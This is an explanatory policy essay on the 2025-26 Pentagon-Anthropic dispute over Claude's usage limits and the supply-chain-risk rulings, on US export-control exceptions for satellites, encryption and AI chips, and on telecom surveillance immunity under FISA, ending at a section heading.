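In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop military uses of AI. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. The military already used Anthropic's model, Claude, through other contractors. Those contractors had accepted Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

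That fall the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered exceptions to its limits, but the military would have had to call and request them in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).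 Michael feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working.

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

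Both positions are reasonable, and ordinarily a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can go elsewhere. But on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. It was also doubtful that the Act would have worked. Title I lets the government put its orders first, but National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) describes its use against an AI company's safeguards as legally untested.

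Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon didn't invoke the Act. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defense. The following week the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Two courts disagree

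Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California trial court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
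| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, because a chance to respond afterward was enough |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By then the government had largely dropped its concern about installed models and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence for this. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

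The appeals court judges gave more weight to future versions of Claude. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the 2018 law doesn't require bad intent. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever.

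This reasoning would apply to every AI developer, since all of them shape their models through training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it openly refused the Pentagon's terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not honest enforcement of a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

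For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California ruling blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

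### The price of depending on the state

Google had a much easier time refusing the Pentagon in 2018. After thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, the company declined to renew its contract. The Pentagon didn't blacklist Google, and seven years later gave it one of the $200 million agreements.

The Anthropic dispute shows that security-based exceptions to purchasing law can hurt a company as well as help it. The rules that make military sales slow and expensive also protect sellers. For example, before the government bars a contractor for misconduct, it normally has to give notice and let the contractor respond. Section 3252 omits that procedure, presumably because Congress was thinking of hostile foreign suppliers. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to postpone it in urgent cases. A flexible agreement may let a company negotiate limits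 on use, but it doesn't stop the government from using other powers when it dislikes those limits.

Those powers matter more when the government can reach more of a company's business. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the measures would cut its revenue from contractors and other defense-related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic could still refuse because it had many other customers. A company that sold mainly to the military would probably have had to give in.

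The government also depended on Anthropic. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designations in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, the company's new model. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

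## Export exceptions for satellites, encryption and AI chips

Military suppliers and other technology companies also need the government's permission to sell some of their products abroad. The State Department controls exports of weapons and other military goods on its munitions list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a second list of goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a license, depending on the customer and country. Officials judge some applications case by case and review others under a presumption of denial, which means they normally refuse them. A license exception lets a company ship without applying if it meets published conditions. Commerce's rules are generally looser than State's, so companies also get relief when a product moves from the munitions list to Commerce's list.

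In disputes over exports, both sides usually argue from national security. In most of the earlier cases, the firms made security arguments while their critics argued mainly from fairness, competition or cost.

### Satellites go to Commerce and back

American companies began launching satellites on Chinese rockets around 1990 because the price was low. The practice was sensitive from the start because launching a satellite resembles releasing a warhead, as the Senate Intelligence Committee heard in 1998. President George H. W. Bush moved some commercial satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control in 1992, and President Clinton moved most of the others in 1996. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, Clinton's reasons were chiefly commercial. But his administration also offered China space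 cooperation as a "carrot" for tightening its own controls on missile exports.

By then two launches had failed. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded with a Hughes satellite aboard, and in February 1996 another, carrying a satellite built by Loral, crashed near the launch site. Insurers wanted to know the causes before covering more launches, so engineers from the two companies investigated and shared their findings with the Chinese. Hughes had cleared its work with a Commerce official who lacked the authority to approve it. A review team led by Loral sent China a draft report without asking the State Department. The team had examined the rocket's guidance system, and better guidance would also help a missile.

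In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Six months later, Congress passed a defense act for fiscal 1999 that returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999 and required Defense Department monitors at foreign launches. Before any transfer of satellite technology to China, the president also had to certify to Congress that it would not harm American launch companies or help China improve its missiles, according to The Space Review. Both cases were settled for well below the price of a large communications satellite. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

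Congress's remedy did not fit the violations well. The violations mainly concerned rockets, as CSIS points out, but several members of Congress blamed them on looser satellite controls. Clinton's 1996 transfer could not have caused Hughes's actions in 1995, and companies had needed State's permission to help a foreign rocket program all along. Congress could have punished the companies and sent monitors to Chinese launches without changing the rules for a satellite sold to Canada and launched from French Guiana.

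### How much business the controls cost

According to the Satellite Industry Association, American companies took about 63% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the three years before the change and averaged about 42% in the years after it. Another widely quoted figure, for commercial satellites, fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008. Manufacturers blamed the controls. Foreign customers waited a long time for licenses, and even a technical meeting with the buyer's engineers could require approval. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised a satellite with no parts on the munitions list and sold several to customers who launched them from China.

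The timing is suggestive, but other things changed at about the same time. Orders for commercial satellites collapsed after the telecommunications boom ended in 2001. European manufacturers had merged into larger companies, their governments supported them, and a weak euro made their products cheaper. The market is also small enough for the percentages to fluctuate a lot. In a year with 20 orders, a single contract accounts for five percentage points.

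In a government survey, companies reported that the controls had cost them roughly $600 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about 1% of the American space industry's revenue. The companies had some reason to exaggerate because they wanted looser rules, but even their figure suggests that the controls caused only part of the decline. However, the survey may have missed customers who never asked an American company for a bid. Small suppliers probably suffered most, because they had fewer sales over which to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork.

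The case for moving satellites back to Commerce eventually included a security argument. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security, and that the existing rules were hurting suppliers the military needed. Congress agreed, and the defense act for fiscal 2013 allowed the move but kept the ban on exports to China. This change in the law took 14 years because Congress had put the 1998 restriction in a statute. Most commercial satellites moved to Commerce's list in November 2014.

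Under an older exception, American companies could send many military goods to Canada without a license. In April 1999, during the same scare, the State Department sharply narrowed this exemption because some buyers had used Canada as a route to countries that could not legally get the goods. Canada responded by tightening its own export law and registering the companies that handled controlled goods. The State Department restored part of the exemption in 2001. The restoration probably took two years instead of 14 because Canada could fix the problem that had led to the restrictions.

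### Why the encryption exceptions lasted

Encryption software was also on the munitions list in the early 1990s. Companies could generally export it only if it was weak, which for most products meant a 40-bit key. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit message in three and a half hours. At the same speed, breaking a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

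The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to be able to read foreign messages, and the FBI feared that strong encryption would spread to criminals at home. In late 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce's list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a spare key. Few customers wanted such products, and the administration dropped this condition for 56-bit products in 1998. It also let companies export stronger encryption to banks, insurers and some other customers. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a one-time technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and Cuba. It relaxed the rules further that October.

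Part of the pressure came from a lawsuit. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he would need a license. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer source code is speech and that the government cannot make people ask permission before they speak. A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 an appeals court panel upheld the ruling, 2 to 1. That September the administration announced it would relax the rules. Two weeks later the appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but they never ruled because the new rules had changed the dispute.

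Bernstein's suit created a serious risk that the government would lose, but it did not get the export rules struck down for everyone. The 2000 rules largely removed that risk by letting people publish source code online if they notified the government.

Foreign competition was probably at least as important. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. A foreign bank that couldn't buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it elsewhere, so the controls cost American firms sales without doing much to keep messages readable by the US government. By then, more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

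Security was also a good reason for the exceptions. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members had seen classified evidence, concluded that wider use of encryption would on balance help the United States, partly by protecting its banks, telephone networks and power systems.

The encryption exceptions survived a much greater shock than the one that ended the satellite exemption. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg proposed requiring encryption products to give the government access, but he dropped the idea within weeks. New export limits could not have recalled software that people around the world had already copied, and they would have faced Bernstein's constitutional argument again. Millions of people also depended on encryption to shop and bank online. The satellite exemption, by contrast, involved a few manufacturers, an identifiable Chinese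 customer and a scandal that was easy to explain.

The government also kept some oversight through the technical reviews, which showed the NSA what companies were exporting. The agency found other ways to read messages. Documents leaked in 2013 described a program costing about $250 million a year that included covertly influencing the design of commercial products. Because it had lost the export limits, the government had moved some of its effort into work hidden from companies and the public.

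### Exceptions in the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It required licenses to export advanced AI chips to almost every country and, for the first time, to export some AI models' weights. Exceptions in the rule exempted much of this trade from licensing. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes them as a way to ease low-risk deals with trusted partners.

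One exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. Another let buyers in most other countries receive up to the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H200 chips each year. This limit was measured by "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. A third covered chips sent abroad for development and manufacturing. Data center operators could also apply for "validated end user" status, which would let them import larger numbers of chips without a license for each shipment.

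The Biden administration called the rule necessary for national security, according to Kharon, while Nvidia and some other companies opposed it. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Companies no longer needed the exceptions once the restrictions were gone, so in this case the industry was glad to lose them.

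Not enforcing the diffusion rule created an accidental exemption. The rule would have covered chips bound for Chinese companies' operations in other countries, and without it exporters could argue that many of these sales needed no license. BIS closed this loophole with new guidance about a year later. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, and that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them.

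BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exception for manufacturing survived. The bureau also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared buyers there would divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage they will want to keep.

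### Renting chips instead of buying them

The November rule also narrowed an older exemption. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced chip could therefore legally rent time on one in another country.

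Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more computing power than roughly 760 H200s to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on shipping hardware.

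### The Korean factories in China

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of such equipment in October 2022, it gave them temporary permission to keep importing it. A year later it gave their Chinese factories validated-end-user status, which let them import approved tools without individual licenses. South Korea is a US ally, and disrupting the factories might have helped the companies' Chinese competitors.

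In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and said it intended to let the factories keep operating but not expand or upgrade. In December it granted both companies annual licenses for 2026. The factories kept running, but under a permission that the government could reconsider every year instead of a standing one.

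### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within the limits on exports to China. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a license, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

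The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to stop unauthorized people from using them remotely. Shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

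Routing the chips through the United States also has a financial purpose. Trump had said the government would take 25% of the sales, but federal law does not allow the department to charge for an export license. He instead imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the country on their way to foreign customers. Unlike the earlier exemptions, this one earns the government money, which gives officials a reason unrelated to security to approve sales.

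Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy it, and that without the sales, Nvidia's Chinese rivals will get the revenue and experience they need to catch up. Opponents answer that China can't yet make enough good chips, so each H200 adds to the computing power available to its AI developers and its military.

China's own policy has weakened both arguments for now. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China then began admitting limited numbers under its own import licenses. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries had gone to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of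 the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China. These limits indicate that the Chinese government does not intend to let its companies become dependent on the chips.

Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved far more chips for China than had arrived there. Export license applications are normally confidential, but on November 19 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his legal authority to release details of those for AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS approved about 880,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000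 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. But some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so not every approval went against an existing Pentagon designation. The chips are also marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are therefore better evidence of how BIS judged the applications than of what China received. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff at BIS to approve H200 sales faster.

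As of early December 2026, H200 sales remain legal with a license. The administration can change that without Congress, much as a president can grant or withdraw an exemption from pollution rules. The Star's *Jensen Huang's departure may signal tighter US controls on AI chip exports* (2026) reported in November that policy might tighten while Congress debates the annual defense bill. If Congress writes a ban into law, the satellite case suggests that the ban should include an expiry date or a way for officials to adjust the technical limits. AI chips improve much faster than satellites did, so a limit that matched the threat in 2026 could be badly out of date long before 14 years had passed.

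## Immunity for telephone companies that helped with surveillance

Six decades before Congress gave telephone companies immunity for helping the government eavesdrop, telegraph companies asked for similar protection and received only a promise. During the Second World War, censorship laws gave the military access to all international telegrams. When the war ended in August 1945, Army representatives went to New York to ask RCA, ITT and Western Union, the three big international carriers, to keep handing over copies.

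A 1934 law prohibited telegraph employees from divulging customers' messages, and the companies' lawyers advised that the plan would be illegal in peacetime. The companies agreed to it anyway, provided that the Attorney General personally promised to protect them from lawsuits and the government started making the arrangement legal at once, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), part of a Senate investigation of the intelligence agencies. But the operation, code-named Shamrock, began without an opinion from the Attorney General, according to Snider's *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, a memoir by the committee lawyer who investigated it.

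The companies remained nervous, and each let only two or three people know about Shamrock. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that they would not face federal prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year he quietly asked Congress to amend the 1934 law. The amendment never reached a vote, partly because his department did not want senators discussing it in public. The companies got another assurance from the next defense secretary in 1949 and apparently never asked again.

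The NSA, which had taken over Shamrock, ran it until May 1975. By the program's last years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies had understood that the government wanted only foreign targets' messages. But from 1967 to 1973, the NSA also searched for the names of Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. It never told the companies it was doing this, and they never asked.

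President Ford urged the Senate committee not to publish what it had found. Louis Tordella, the NSA's former deputy director, had warned Snider that naming the companies would expose them to lawsuits and make others reluctant to help for years. Snider agreed and recommended leaving the names out. The committee published the names in November 1975, and customers sued the companies.

Snider later concluded that he had worried too much. Companies kept working with the intelligence agencies, though they consulted lawyers more often and put agreements in writing. His view carries some weight because he had expected the opposite and went on to become the CIA's inspector general. But the companies had not paid damages. In 1978 a federal appeals court accepted the government's state secrets claim in a suit by antiwar protesters, which kept them from finding out whether the NSA had intercepted their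 messages.

### The rules Congress wrote in 1978

Congress responded to the committee's findings with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to persuade a judge on a new, secret court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent.

The new rules also gave telephone companies a fairly simple test for immunity. A company could not be sued if it had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General that the law did not require a court order. A company that took part in illegal wiretapping without either could owe each victim at least $1,000, or at least $10 billion for 10 million customers.

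### Letters from the government after September 11

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without the surveillance court's approval if the agency suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also began bulk collection of records of Americans' calls and internet use.

The government regularly sent letters to the companies that helped, and the Senate intelligence committee later read them. In every letter, the government told the company that the president had authorized the activity, and in all but one it added that the Attorney General had determined the activity to be lawful. The remaining letter, which covered a period of less than 60 days, attributed that determination to the White House counsel. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to endorse part of the program, and Bush renewed the program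 over their objections.

The New York Times revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. In May 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA call records, and that Qwest had refused because its lawyers doubted this was legal without a court order. Verizon and BellSouth disputed the report, and USA Today later acknowledged that it could not confirm the two companies had contracts with the NSA.

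Six days before the USA Today story, Bush had given John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, the power to excuse companies from keeping accurate books and accounting controls for national security work. Securities law has allowed this since 1977 if the head of the responsible agency directs it in writing under the president's authority. A company could use such a directive to keep a secret contract out of its accounts. Each directive lasts a year unless the agency renews it, and agencies must send Congress's intelligence committees an annual summary. Investors have no way to know which companies, if any, have received one.

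### *Hepting v. AT&T*

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied documents about a locked room in a San Francisco office where equipment received a copy of the internet traffic passing through the building. The government joined the case and asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege.

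Walker refused in July 2006. The government had confirmed the wiretapping, and AT&T had said publicly that it helped the government when the law allowed, so he thought the general subject of the suit was hardly a secret. AT&T also claimed immunity for acting in good faith, but Walker rejected this because he thought no reasonable company could have believed that the dragnet the customers described was legal.

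Five days later, a judge in Chicago dismissed a similar suit over call records under the state secrets privilege. The privilege had protected the telegraph companies, but it was too unpredictable for the telephone companies to rely on. By 2007 they faced more than 40 suits, most of them before Judge Walker.

### The stopgap law and the fight over immunity

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government order companies to help monitor people who were probably abroad, without a separate court order for each target. Companies that obeyed were immune from suit, but the Act did not affect suits already in court. The Act expired in February 2008 while the House and Senate were arguing over those suits.

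Yahoo had refused to obey one of the new orders because it considered the order unconstitutional. The surveillance court held that the order remained binding after the Act expired, and the government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo gave in, then lost its appeal. The government could compel this help, so it evidently did not need to offer immunity for past conduct to get it.

Supporters of immunity were more concerned about help the government could not compel, for example in the first days of an emergency. Senator Jon Kyl, in the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2007* (2008), quoted a 1928 opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wanted citizens to assist the law "not faintly and with lagging steps". Kyl also opposed a compromise that would have made the government the defendant in place of the companies. The companies would have owed no damages, but lawyers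 could still have questioned their employees, and the case might have revealed which companies had helped. Kyl therefore wanted the litigation itself to end.

In the same debate, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had voted for the bill in committee, called the parallels with Shamrock "uncanny". She wanted Congress to state more firmly that presidents could not bypass FISA.

The best argument against the immunity was that the 1978 rules already protected companies that held the required certification. The companies needed a new law only if they had helped without that certification, and their large legal departments knew the rules. Supporters replied that secrecy kept the companies from using this protection. In March 2008 the House passed a narrower remedy for that problem, a bill that would have let judges read the classified papers in private and apply the existing law.

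Supporters could still argue that immunity was fair because the companies had received written assurances. That argument is convincing for the autumn of 2001 but harder to accept for 2006, when the companies had already had years to ask for a court order.

The House gave way in June 2008 and passed a bill that included the immunity, 293 to 129. On July 9 the Senate rejected three amendments to the bill and then passed it.

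| Senate vote, July 9, 2008 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the immunity | 32 | 66 |
| Grant it only if a court found the surveillance constitutional | 37 | 61 |
| Delay it until after inspectors general had reported | 42 | 56 |
| Pass the bill | 69 | 28 |

Senator Barack Obama, then running for president, voted to remove the immunity and then for the bill that contained it.

The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 also replaced the stopgap law with section 702, under which the surveillance court approves the government's general procedures for monitoring foreigners abroad, for up to a year at a time. The government can then direct companies to help. Companies are immune from lawsuits for complying, and they can challenge a directive in the surveillance court.

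### How section 802 works

The immunity for past help is in section 802 of FISA, now in the U.S. Code under *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses*. It takes effect when the Attorney General certifies to the court that one of five things is true:

1. The company acted under an order from the surveillance court.
2. It had a written certification of the kind that already gave immunity.
3. It acted under a directive authorized by statute, such as one under section 702.
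4. It helped with a counterterrorism program that the president authorized between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007, and it had a written request describing the program as authorized by the president and "determined to be lawful".
5. It did not provide the alleged help.

The fourth ground is the one that protected the telephone companies. The program did not have to be lawful, but someone had to have determined that it was, and the U.S. Code does not specify who. A letter that relied on the White House counsel's opinion could therefore qualify. The period this ground covers ends on the day the Attorney General announced that the surveillance court was now supervising the wiretapping.

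The judge must then dismiss the case if "substantial evidence" supports the certification. The government meets this lenient standard if a reasonable person could accept its evidence. The judge may read the underlying letters and orders, but mainly to check that they exist and contain the required statements, not to decide whether the surveillance was legal.

If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the papers without the customers or their lawyers present. The customers can argue about the law but cannot see the evidence. The judge can announce the dismissal and describe the legal standard, but cannot reveal which of the five grounds applied. The public ruling would therefore be the same whether the company had copied every email on its network for the NSA or refused to help.

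### The end of the lawsuits

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification in September 2008. Walker dismissed the suits against the companies in June 2009, even though three years earlier he had doubted that AT&T could have believed its conduct was legal.

The customers appealed, arguing that Congress had given the Attorney General too much power over their cases and that he was not neutral because his own department had approved the program. The appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011. It held that Congress had given the Attorney General an adequate standard to apply and had left enough for the judge to review. It also noted that customers could still sue the government. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2012.

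Lawsuits against the government failed, and no ruling that the warrantless program was illegal survived appeal. In 2010 Walker held the government liable for wiretapping an Islamic charity, but an appeals court overturned the judgment in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed such claims. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702, 5 to 4, because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's suit against the NSA began in 2008 and failed in 2022, largely because of secrecy.

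### What the overseers found before 2013

Congress arranged some oversight in place of the lawsuits. The 2008 Act required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the warrantless program, and they published an unclassified report in July 2009. They criticized the Justice Department for relying at first on a single lawyer, John Yoo, whose legal analysis his successors found seriously flawed. They also found that intelligence officials struggled to name cases in which the program had made a clear difference. But the public version did not identify the companies or explain the bulk collection of records.

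In 2006 the surveillance court began ordering telephone companies to supply their call records under the Patriot Act, so the companies no longer depended on letters from the government. The NSA was supposed to check new records automatically only against phone numbers it reasonably suspected of having terrorist links. In early 2009 it admitted to the court that only about 1,900 of the 17,800 numbers on its alert list met this test. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the safeguards had never worked properly.

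In 2011 another judge on the court, John Bates, found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under section 702. He held that the way the agency handled them violated the Constitution, and the NSA changed its procedures. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program.

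These rulings are evidence of oversight, and a civil jury would probably have struggled to do the same technical work. But the judges depended on the NSA to report its own mistakes, heard no opposing lawyer in these cases, and issued their opinions in secret. Voters still knew nothing of either ruling in December 2012, when the Senate rejected amendments that would have required more disclosure and then voted 73 to 23 to renew section 702 for five years.

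In June 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The government soon released the Walton and Bates opinions. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it knew of no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the phone records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program.

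The customers in *Hepting* and the related suits had challenged the legality of bulk collection in open court in 2006. The state secrets privilege might have stopped them anyway, so section 802 may not be solely responsible for the seven-year wait. But the institutions that remained had mostly examined whether the NSA was following the court's rules, and had paid much less attention to whether Congress had authorized the collection.

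### Reform in 2015 and a wider reach in 2024

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request those connected to a specific search term, such as a phone number. The Act also required the government to release significant opinions of the surveillance court, at least in summary, and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy.

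Companies that complied with the new orders got immunity and payment for their costs. This immunity is much easier to defend than the 2008 immunity, because a company that obeys a court order has little choice. Congress left section 802 in place.

The next major change expanded the range of companies the government could compel. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company, reportedly a data center operator, was not an "electronic communication service provider" and did not have to obey a section 702 directive. A higher court agreed in 2023. In April 2024 Congress renewed section 702 for two years and widened the definition to cover any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The new definition excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

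Critics noted that almost any business with a Wi-Fi router has access to such equipment. The Justice Department promised to use the new clause only for the type of company in the court case. Like Forrestal's 1947 promise to the telegraph companies, this promise does not bind later administrations. In 2026 a Senate bill, S. 3893, proposed to narrow the definition.

### Whether AI companies are covered

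A company that runs an AI chatbot over the internet almost certainly falls within the 2024 definition. The law already covered companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, and a chatbot company processes its users' messages and usually stores them. It also has access to the servers that do this, which would bring it under the clause added in 2024.

No published ruling has settled the matter. The legal definition of communication covers nearly any electronic transfer of writing or data and does not require a human at the other end, which would count against a company's argument that typing to a program is not communication. The case for covering a developer that only publishes a model for others to download is weaker, because the developer never sees users' conversations. The Justice Department's promise would make little difference to chatbot companies, since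 it limits only the clause added in 2024.

Under a section 702 directive, an AI company could have to hand over a foreign user's conversations, and the user could not sue it for complying. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's contract terms on surveillance, but its usage policy would be no defense to a directive. To avoid complying, it would have to persuade the surveillance court that the directive was unlawful. It is much less certain that the government could also require a company to have its model search or summarize those conversations, because the law requires whatever assistance is necessary to acquire the information, and analysis normally comes afterward.

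The government can also buy personal data from commercial brokers without a directive or court order. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress in June 2026 to end these purchases, arguing that AI makes mass analysis of such data far more revealing. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have ended them, but the Senate never voted on it.

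### Section 702 expires

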